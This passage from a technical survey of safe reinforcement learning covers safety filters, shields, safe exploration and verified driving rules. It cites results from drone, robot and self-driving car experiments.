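Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can reach. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states and treats the disturbance as an opponent, much as in the game used to compute a shield. It can handle safe sets of any shape and guarantees safety against every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

However, the calculation needs a grid over the state space. With 100 points per variable, the car's gap and speed require 10,000 points, but a drone with 12 state variables would require 10²⁴. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables, except for systems with special structure.

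*Set-based* reachability does more of its computation at run time. It calculates an outer estimate of the states a proposed action could lead to, and accepts the action if the whole estimate lies in a known safe set. If the car's speed reading of 20 m/s can be off by 0.5 m/s, the filter has to allow for 20.5 m/s and requires braking at 4.9 m/s² instead of 3.8 m/s². For most ways of representing the sets, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The sets must have fairly simple shapes, so the filter may reject some safe actions.

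Both methods lose their guarantee if a disturbance or sensor error exceeds its assumed bound. The run-time check must also finish before the next action is due. If it does not, or if it finds no safe action, the system needs a fallback controller known to be safe.

### Predictive filters

At each step, a *predictive filter* searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, that respects all state and actuator limits, and that ends in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The filter therefore does not need the whole safe set in advance. For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it is standing still before the obstacle. The plan is then to brake at 3.8 m/s² for one step and at 8 m/s² until the car stops. The filter applies the first action and plans again.

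If the solver finds no plan at the next step, the filter carries out the rest of the previous plan. This also covers numerical failures and missed deadlines, provided the car has moved as predicted. A robust version allows for bounded disturbances by planning for a tube of possible states around the predicted path.

The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set. After one step at 3.8 m/s², the car needs about five more steps to stop. A filter that planned only three steps ahead would find no plan, since even full braking leaves the car moving at 8 m/s after 1.5 s. The car would be in a safe state but have no earlier plan to fall back on. Longer plans take more computing time, and Krasowski and colleagues note that robust versions of the filter for fast systems are often limited to linear models.

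Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a predictive filter on a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight partly outside its permitted area. In simulation, the filter planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second. They *softened* the state constraints, meaning the solver could break a limit at a high penalty instead of reporting that no solution exists. As a result, 0.22% of training steps still violated a constraint, compared with 83% without a filter or any penalty.

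The guarantee was weaker still in their preparations for real flights. The largest model error they measured was 0.127, but they set the bound at 0.052 because many of the large errors were outliers. In simulated training with this bound, softened constraints and added noise, 2.7% to 11.9% of steps violated a constraint, depending on the training penalty. A robust filter guarantees zero violations only if the designer keeps the constraints hard and chooses a bound that covers every error.

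### Which action the learner is credited with

When the filter changes an action, the learning algorithm has to record either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter substituted. If it records the proposed action, the filter is in effect part of the environment. The car's policy then gets the same reward for coasting as for braking at 1 or 3 m/s², because the filter replaces all three with braking at 3.8 m/s².

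Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A perfectly accurate critic would assign the three proposals the same value, so it would give the policy no direction to move in. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 14.4 for coasting, 7.8 for braking at 1 and 0.6 for braking at 3, so the policy learns to brake harder.

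Koenighofer and colleagues recommend recording the corrected action when using shields, since that is the action actually taken, but on-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that recorded actions come from the current policy. In a simulated drone task, Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the corrected action helped when the filter chose the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, but hurt when the filter substituted a less similar one. Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best in both cases and earned more reward than training without a filter.

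A third option is to make the filter the last layer of the policy network and calculate gradients through it. Aliasing is a bigger problem here because small changes to an unsafe proposal in the direction of the correction do not alter the final action, so the gradient in that direction is always zero. When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the learned critic often produce a nonzero gradient that the policy can follow.

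Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random and learn only the value of each state, the updates are also identical. The two arrangements differed for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action. Without a remedy for aliasing, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better in three of four tasks. With a remedy, filtering inside the policy did as well or better but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

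Penalties can also discourage good behaviour near the boundary. In a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, the penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a proof that training with a filter need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. An overcautious filter can still rule out good policies. In the car example, the filter with the barrier condition at κ = 1 requires braking at 6 m/s², so the car could not brake at 3.8 m/s² however long the policy was trained.

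### Dependence on the filter

A policy can come to depend on a filter, as it can on a shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on the simulated drone by evaluating each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
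| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With a small correction penalty, the policy was almost useless without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 made the average return the same with and without the filter, with little downside, although returns without the filter varied widely. Whatever the penalty, every policy broke the constraints without the filter.

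Adding a filter only after training also lowered the return by about 10% for the policy trained with no penalty. Such a policy keeps choosing actions that the filter blocks, which can cause a jerky motion called *chattering*. On a real drone, training with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 raised the average return over five flights from 264 to 316. Penalising violations without a filter in training achieved most of this gain, with an average return of 312.

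Combined with a correction penalty and a rule that episodes start only where the filter has a solution, the filter also let training reach a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than training with none of these. Each step took about five times as long to compute, however, so the method is most useful when experience is hard to collect.

### Replacement, projection and masking

The closest safe action is not always the best one. Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with *action replacement*, which substitutes a random safe action or a fallback controller's command, and with *action masking*, which works like a pre-shield.

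When the policy proposes coasting, projection brakes the car at 3.8 m/s², which leaves no distance to spare. Random replacement picks a braking value between 3.8 and 8 m/s². At the average value of 5.9, the car has 2.6 m to spare after one step, and with full braking it keeps all 5 m. Masking rescales the policy's output to fit a safe range. The version in the comparison requires this range to have the same centre as the full action range. If the policy can command braking from 0 to 8 m/s², the masked range is therefore only 3.8 to 4.2, although any value from 3.8 to 8 is safe.

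Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on a pendulum and a drone moving in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten runs each. None of the methods violated a constraint. In the drone task, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. Projection sometimes failed to find a solution because of small numerical errors, and it tended to leave very few safe actions for the next step, as it does for the car. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

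Later work suggests that projection can perform better than the original ranking implies, because part of its weakness came from how the policy learned. Markgraf and colleagues' remedies improved its results in most of their tests, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues obtained good drone flights with it. Neither paper compared projection with replacement, so neither contradicts the original ranking, but that ranking is based on two simple stabilisation tasks.

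Choosing a replacement action at random also ignores the task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) therefore simulate several steps ahead and pick the safe action with the best expected outcome. They have tested this only in grid worlds.

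## Keeping within limits while the environment is unknown

A shield needs a list of possible outcomes, and a safety filter needs a bound on how far the real system can depart from its model. If these are unknown, an agent has to estimate them from experience while staying within its limits. It needs some prior knowledge to do this, because otherwise it cannot tell whether its first action is safe. Every method below therefore starts from something known, such as a policy that already meets the limits.

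### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Limited data give a range of plausible values. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its average cost per trip at or below 1 and has these ranges for three routes:

| Route | Plausible reward | Plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 4 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Alley | 3 to 9 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Bridge | 6 to 12 | 0.5 to 1.6 |

The standard method is to assume the highest plausible value for both reward (optimism) and cost (pessimism). Optimism makes the robot try the alley, which might earn 9, instead of staying on the main road for at most 5. If the alley turns out to earn less, the robot loses a little reward and goes back. A wrong guess about cost could do harm, so the robot acts only where it would stay within the limit even under the worst plausible model.

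The bridge fails this test if the robot takes it on every trip. But the limit applies to an average, so the robot can take the bridge on one trip in seven and the alley on the other six. The worst plausible average cost is then (1.6 + 6 × 0.9)/7 = 1. The bridge trips narrow the range of plausible costs for the bridge, and if the true cost is 0.8, the robot can eventually use it every time. A limit on each trip would not allow this mixing.

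### DOPE

*DOPE* (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration; Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) turns this device into an algorithm for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. The algorithm requires a *baseline policy* whose known average cost d_b is below the limit d. Training then goes as follows.

1. For the first K₀ episodes, the agent runs the baseline policy and records what happens.
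2. Before each later episode, it estimates every transition probability, reward and cost, and puts a confidence interval around each. Together the intervals form the *confidence set*, which contains all the models that are still plausible.
3. It adds a penalty to each estimated cost and a bonus to each estimated reward. Both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits.
4. It solves a linear programme for the policy with the highest adjusted reward whose adjusted cost is at most d. The programme may also pick the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set, which is the second dose of optimism.

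Favourable probabilities could make a dangerous policy appear to have a low average cost. The cost penalty prevents this because it is at least as large as any increase in average cost from replacing the chosen probabilities with the true ones.

For an estimated probability p̂, the interval extends on each side by

√(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n), with L = log(2SAHK/δ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, K is the number of episodes, and δ sets the confidence level. With 21 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 1%, L is about 25. After 1,000 visits, an estimate of 0.5 still has a margin of error of about ±0.28.

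Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy used in the K episodes has an expected cost within the limit. The regret bound grows like SH³√(AK)/(d − d_b), ignoring logarithms, and the initial wait K₀ grows like S²AH⁴/(d − d_b)². Halving d − d_b, the gap between the limit and the baseline policy's expected cost, doubles the regret bound and quadruples the wait.

That wait can be long even for a small problem. In one test with 21 states, a base station streamed video to a device with a 20-packet buffer and could use its fast service in at most 5 of 10 steps on average. If the baseline policy uses the fast service in 1 of 10 steps on average, the expression for K₀ comes to about 550,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

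Bura and colleagues also tested a three-state circle and a small warehouse, with 20 runs per task. DOPE never exceeded the limit on expected cost. An earlier method with optimism but no pessimism had lower regret but broke the limit repeatedly. Another method, with pessimism but only one form of optimism, was safe but stayed with the baseline policy for long stretches. DOPE's guarantee covers only each policy's expected cost. It also requires a table of states and actions, and Bura and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

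### How many clean runs count as evidence

A user who doubts a theorem's assumptions can test a policy and count failures instead. If the policy fails with probability p in each run, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls to 5% at n = ln 0.05/ln 0.99, or about 298. Roughly 300 runs without a failure therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

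Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. The number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the rate, so it takes about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1% and 3 million for one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99% adds fewer runs than lowering the rate tenfold, and takes about 460 runs for the 1% rate. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for the 1% rate at 95% confidence from 300 runs to about 470.

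The runs must also be independent and use the same policy. Three hundred drone flights on one calm afternoon provide little evidence about wind. A learner that updates its policy 1,000 times would need 300,000 runs to test every version at the 1% level. Learning a model of the environment avoids most of this repetition, because data on how wind moves a drone still apply when the policy changes.

### Safe sets that grow with data

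DOPE learns about each state separately, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. Continuous problems need an assumption that nearby states behave similarly.

Suppose a fan must keep its vibration below 8 mm/s, and an engineer knows that vibration changes by at most 0.1 mm/s for each extra revolution per minute (rpm). If the agent measures 4 mm/s at 500 rpm, speeds up to 540 rpm must be safe. If it then measures 5 mm/s at 540 rpm, the set of speeds known to be safe grows to 570 rpm. Each new measurement can extend the set in this way. But if a resonance around 700 rpm pushes vibration over the limit, the set stops growing before it, and the agent will never find out that the fan runs quietly at 900 rpm.

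A *Gaussian process* replaces the fixed slope with a statistical model. For each untested point, it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near existing data and large far from it. A function called the *kernel* specifies how quickly the unknown quantity can vary. The agent treats a speed as safe if the prediction plus β standard deviations is within the limit. Proofs establish how large β must be, but only under the assumption that the real function is as smooth as the kernel implies. The agent could miss a resonance much narrower than the kernel implies if it lies between two measurements that are within the limit.

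#### Sampling plausible dynamics

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole policies. Finding the worst model in a continuous confidence set is usually intractable, so the algorithm draws M random models from the Gaussian process. It then considers only policies whose expected cost is within a tightened limit under all M models, and looks for the one with the highest predicted reward. After each episode it clips the models to the new, narrower confidence intervals, which usually lets more policies meet the limit.

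This method requires exploration through a constraint instead of adding a bonus to the reward. Each policy must visit states whose total uncertainty is at least a set amount. If the most rewarding policy already meets this requirement, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has little left to learn, so it stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy.

The proof requires Gaussian noise, a prior model with a known bound B on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model the prior allows. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy in training then meets the limit in expectation. Under further conditions on the kernel, training ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach from the initial safe ones without crossing an unsafe region. The same restriction applies to the fan.

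Safety depends on at least one sample lying within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The limit has to be tightened by ζ√m·T²·C/σ, where m is the number of state variables, T the episode length, C the largest cost per step and σ the noise level. With m = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping this margin to 1 requires ζ = 0.000005. Even ignoring the part of the sample bound that depends on ζ, about 9,000 samples are needed for four state variables and 27 million for eight when B = 2 and δ = 5%. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

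In simulation, the algorithm had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five runs of each task. It stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car, which made 60 control decisions a second, to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. Training started from recorded drives, and over three runs the car improved on its initial policy while staying within the cost limit. The theorem does not apply to this test because the car's models were neural networks.

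#### Recovery with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that limits the probability of leaving the safe region during a run. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a safe set in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and the backup controller then took over. If the predicted range of states stays in the safe region and ends inside the safe set within N steps, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

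The permitted risk adds up over the run, so a risk of 0.01% per step gives a lower bound of 90% on the probability that 1,000 steps are all safe. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that its predictions are close to normally distributed. Early in training, the Gaussian process was not well calibrated, and violations occurred.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. The table gives the return and the safety probability at the end of training for four of the tasks.

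| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 31 / 100% | 152 / 98% | 171 / 81% |
| Mountain car | 91 / 100% | −30 / 99.5% | 73 / 88% |
| Navigation, fourth obstacle layout | 15.5 / 100% | 8.6 / 92% | 33 / 0% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% |

The shield's safety probability was 100% in all ten tasks, but the comparison is uneven because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller. In Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, and the return of 1,000 was only the bonus for not falling over. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its safe set. Obtaining these may require knowledge of the dynamics. The Hopper controller, for example, came from a linear approximation of the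 simulator.

### Shields with learned probabilities

A probabilistic shield can use estimated transition probabilities, but small samples make the estimates unreliable. An accident with a true probability of 2% is absent from 100 samples about 13% of the time, and a shield using the resulting estimate of zero would not guard against it.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval and builds the shield for the worst probabilities in those intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield permits keeps the total probability of harm within the limit, both during and after training.

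The shield also avoids much of the usual overcaution by making the agent declare in advance how it will divide its risk among the possible next states. In the earlier two-branch example, with a limit of 50%, the agent could assign a risk of 100% to the left branch and none to the right, whereas ProSh had to give both branches the same budget. If the agent knows only that the probability of going left is between 40% and 60%, this assignment has a worst-case total risk of 60%, so the agent must reduce the left branch's risk to 83%. More data narrow the interval and raise this figure towards 100%.

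The 300-run calculation now applies to every action in every state, and all the intervals have to be right at once. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. Under the Clopper-Pearson formula, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, it then takes about 1,050 accident-free samples to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and common alternative, it takes about 53,000.

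No number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer must either list the possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for each one.

The robust shields met the required safety level in tests on video streaming and two kinds of grid game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. As the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities. Shields based on point estimates often broke the limit with small and moderate samples. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield existed.

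Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the measurements. The samples came from a simulator that could start in any state, so collecting them put nothing at risk.

### Learning the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent without such a simulator. The agent knows which transitions are possible but must learn their probabilities from its own episodes. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. By default, the shield permits actions that keep the risk of harm in the next 100 steps at 5% or less. If no action meets that limit, it permits the safest action and those closest to it in risk.

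A cautious shield can block the experience needed to correct it, because it restricts unexplored actions much like dangerous ones. For this reason, 5% of the agent's actions are random and bypass the shield. When Brorholt and colleagues applied the shield to random actions too, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Exempting random actions helps the agent learn, but leaves no safety guarantee during training.

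Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. The table shows how the final policies changed with the number of steps the shield looked ahead. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, and in Crossroads it chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with higher rewards.

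| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward / unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward / unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 / 47.1% | 9.57 / 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.4 / 13.2% | 9.57 / 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 / 4.0% | 5.12 / 0% |
| 200 | 1.2 / 1.5% | 5.12 / 0% |
| No shield | 30.4 / 99.2% | 9.57 / 40.1% |

In Gravity, looking further ahead improved safety but lost almost all the reward. In Crossroads, a shield that looked at most 75 steps ahead did not affect which road the agent chose.

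More frequent updates did not reliably help either. In a task where an ant had to get around a predator, updating every 2,000 episodes gave a reward of 6.1 with 4.0% of episodes unsafe, while updating every 250 gave a reward of −10.7 with 9.7% unsafe. In Gravity, the more frequent updates eliminated unsafe episodes but lowered the reward from 12.9 to −2.3.

Being cautious about probabilities did not always make the policy safer. In an aircraft task, the cautious shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because the agent had visited it often and so had narrow probability intervals for it. A safer route might have existed but looked worse because the agent had less data on it. An *optimistic* shield, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in each interval, allows more exploration and blocks an action only after experience shows it is dangerous.

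### Learning from logged data

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains only on recorded data, so the only risk comes at deployment, especially in states missing from the data. For example, logs from careful drivers contain few skids, so a policy trained on them has little data on how to recover from one.

One remedy is to change the policy that produced the logs only where there are enough data. Suppose that in some state this policy brakes 60% of the time, coasts 30% and accelerates 10%, and that the logs contain too few examples of acceleration. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) keeps acceleration at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of braking and coasting looks better. With enough data, the new policy is unlikely to perform much worse than the old one. But if accelerating in that state is dangerous, the new policy still does it 10% of the time.

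*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield computed from the same logs. The method estimates an interval for each transition probability and allows an action only if, under the worst plausible probabilities, the system can still, with at least a required probability, reach a target state without entering an unsafe one. For an action with no data, the intervals run from almost 0 to 1, so if a crash is one of the possible outcomes, the shield treats a crash as almost certain.

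The method requires a list of unsafe states and possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities. Like the local shields described earlier, it does not account for risks the agent has already taken. In a state where every action lacks data, the shield has no evidence that any of them is safe. SPIBB falls back on the old policy in such states, but that policy is only assumed to be safe there.

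Galesloot and colleagues report that adding the shield to SPIBB improved both average and worst-case performance on four benchmarks, particularly with little data. In most cases, it also prevented the algorithm from producing an unsafe policy.

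## Autonomous driving and drones

A self-driving car must avoid collisions, keep its distance from other vehicles, obey traffic rules and give its passengers a comfortable ride. An average limit suits comfort, because one hard stop matters little in an otherwise smooth trip. It does not suit collisions, and distance and speed need limits that hold at every step. A drone's battery budget can apply to the whole flight, but the drone must stay clear of obstacles throughout.

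Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that a policy can meet an average limit and still behave dangerously in states it seldom visits. They therefore limit the predicted future cost of every action the policy might take. They prefer this to banning risky states. For example, entering a narrow street while another car approaches is riskier than waiting, but a car that never entered could not learn to negotiate its way through.

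### A learned planner and a fixed check

In a common design, a learned planner proposes a manoeuvre and a rule-based or verified layer checks it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, proposed such a split because rare accidents are hard to learn from. If overtaking normally earns a reward between −1 and 1, and one attempt in 100,000 ends in an accident, the penalty for an accident must be above 100,000 to outweigh the other rewards on average. But a penalty of 100,000 gives the reward a variance of about 100,000, so estimating the average reward to within 0.1 takes roughly ten million attempts. The high variance also makes the policy gradient noisy.

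"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" splits driving between a learned policy and a planner that does no learning. The policy outputs only "desires", such as a target speed and which cars to give way to. The planner turns these into a trajectory that satisfies hard safety constraints, so the reward only has to cover comfort and progress. The paper demonstrates the design on a double merge, which is notoriously difficult for conventional planners.

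The learning algorithm can also take the check into account. Ordinary Q-learning values a state by its best action, even if the check would block that action. If changing lanes is worth 10 but unsafe, and staying in lane is worth 6, it values the state at 10, which draws earlier decisions towards a lane change that the check will block. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) consider only the permitted actions in the update, which gives the correct value of 6. They applied this to driving decisions with constraints on safety, keeping right and comfort, and trained on a traffic simulator and on recorded highway traffic. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) also uses the filter's interventions as training data, combining corrective examples with a prediction of how much the policy will need the filter in future.

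### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A check needs a definition of safe driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It interprets the legal duty of care as mathematical rules. RSS guarantees that a car following the rules will never cause an accident, and that there will be no accidents if everyone follows them. It does not guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from hitting it.

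The rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The formula adds the rear car's response and braking distances and subtracts the front car's braking distance.

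With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 40 m. Raising b, the rear car's assumed braking, to 8 m/s² would shorten the gap to 13 m. These parameter values determine how cautiously the car drives, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle them with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

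The main argument for a formal model is the amount of driving needed to show safety by testing alone. According to the 2017 paper, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and society would probably want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing whether a machine meets that standard would take a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three times as many miles, all accident-free. Simulation does not remove the problem, because a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate well may still miss how people react to a strange manoeuvre by another policy.

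*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a proof assistant to prove that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. It also carried the proof over to executable code and compared the model with simulated driving.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic law requires more than keeping a safe distance. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) found legal rules vague and full of exceptions when they translated rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They evaluated the result on a public traffic dataset. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites later formal rules for interstates and intersections.

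For example, a car that keeps its distance can end up too close to the car ahead when someone cuts in. A workable rule gives it time to recover:

always (another car cuts in → within 3 s, the gap is safe again).

Time limits like this one require an extension called metric temporal logic. With steps of 0.5 s, a shield's counter for the 3 s limit has seven possible values, which can multiply the number of states by seven.

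*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) builds formal traffic rules into reinforcement learning for ships. The method predicts the positions other vessels could reach and uses a state diagram to decide which rule has priority. In simulated encounters, the agent always obeyed the rules and never collided, during and after training. Agents without this guarantee often broke rules and collided even after training, including those given information about the rules. Roads are probably harder because they have more traffic and less room to avoid it.

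### Shields that tolerate delay

Cameras and data processing take time, so a self-driving car's data show where other road users were a moment ago. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that allow for this delay and tests them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the experiments more fully.

In one experiment, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights. The shield's model represented each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. Each time step lasted 0.5 s, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car accelerated or braked. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps. A second shield protected pedestrians at a crossing, on the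 assumption that they could move 1 m in any direction per step.

The shields prevented collisions in all the tested situations, though longer delays made them intervene earlier. However, the shields supervised CARLA's standard driving program, which the researchers had made more reckless, rather than a learned policy.

### Automated valet parking

Cano Córdoba also tested a probabilistic shield around a reinforcement-learning controller that followed a planned path through a simulated car park. The shield could change the throttle and brake but not the steering. To keep the model small, he computed a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and allowed only actions that all these shields accepted.

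The model of the car came from repeated runs of a detailed simulation of a real vehicle. Pedestrians moved at random, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s in each direction for elderly people, 2 m/s for other adults and 3 m/s for children. The shield accepted an action if the action's chance of avoiding a collision within a set number of steps was at least a fraction λ of the best achievable chance. With λ = 0.9, for example, an action with a 45% chance of avoiding a collision would pass if the safest action had a 50% chance.

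He compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 random arrangements of pedestrians, for 20 seconds each. The table shows averages over these runs.

| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
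| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

The shield alone gave the smoothest ride and kept a similar distance from pedestrians. Using both systems together led to the most braking and the slowest progress, which Cano Córdoba attributes to excessive caution. The difference in jerk is suggestive at best, because jerk varied widely between runs. He left out collision counts because each scene was designed to end in a collision unless a safety system acted. The experiment is therefore better evidence about comfort than about how often the shield fails.

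### Learning under several limits

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on Safe Bench, a set of CARLA scenarios, with separate costs for collisions and for leaving the lane. They built on Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy when a learned critic predicts too much risk. They added objective suppression, which multiplies the reward's share of the policy update by exp(−κ × total predicted cost). With κ = 1, the reward keeps 90% of its influence at a predicted cost of 0.1 and 5% at a cost of 3.

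| Method | Reward | Collisions | Lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Recovery RL with objective suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13 |

The new method cut collisions by two thirds compared with Recovery RL, but it also reduced reward by a third, a loss Zhou and colleagues call small. These figures are imprecise because each method had only three training runs and each evaluation used only 50 test drives.

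Reducing one kind of harm can increase another. In a test of Recovery RL with a four-legged robot, the robot tended to collapse in front of obstacles when the backup policy's weight on staying upright was too low, and hit more obstacles when it was too high. With κ = 1, objective suppression reduced collisions from 6.5 to 2.9 but increased the rate of collapses from 0.42 to 0.54. The collapse figures varied considerably between training runs.

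In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared Lagrangian methods with safety layers on MetaDrive, a simulator that generates varied road scenarios, and on a simulated drone that had to follow a circle partly outside its permitted area. A step counted as unsafe if the car hit another vehicle or left the road, or if the drone left its area. The table gives the return and the share of unsafe steps at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The unrolled safety layer is their own two-stage method, which makes up to 20 small corrections to each action.

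| Method | Driving: return / unsafe steps | Drone: return / unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (TD3) | 0.80 / 3.8% | 249 / 48% |
| Safety layer | 0.73 / 2.6% | 206 / 19% |
| Recovery RL | 0.78 / 2.8% | 229 / 6.2% |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 / 1.9% | 241 / 5.8% |
| Lagrangian with a multiplier per state | 0.69 / 0.7% | 218 / 6.3% |
| Unrolled safety layer | 0.73 / 0.9% | 242 / 0.2% |

The plain safety layer did poorly because its linear model was inaccurate and covered only one step ahead. In driving, the Lagrangian method with a multiplier for each state was the safest but had the lowest return. Even its 0.7% rate of unsafe steps would be unacceptable on a road, because at ten decisions a second it means an unsafe step about every 15 seconds on average. All the methods also broke the limits during training. With the unrolled safety layer, 1.3% of steps were unsafe over the whole of driving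 training and 5.4% over drone training.

### Tests on real vehicles and drones

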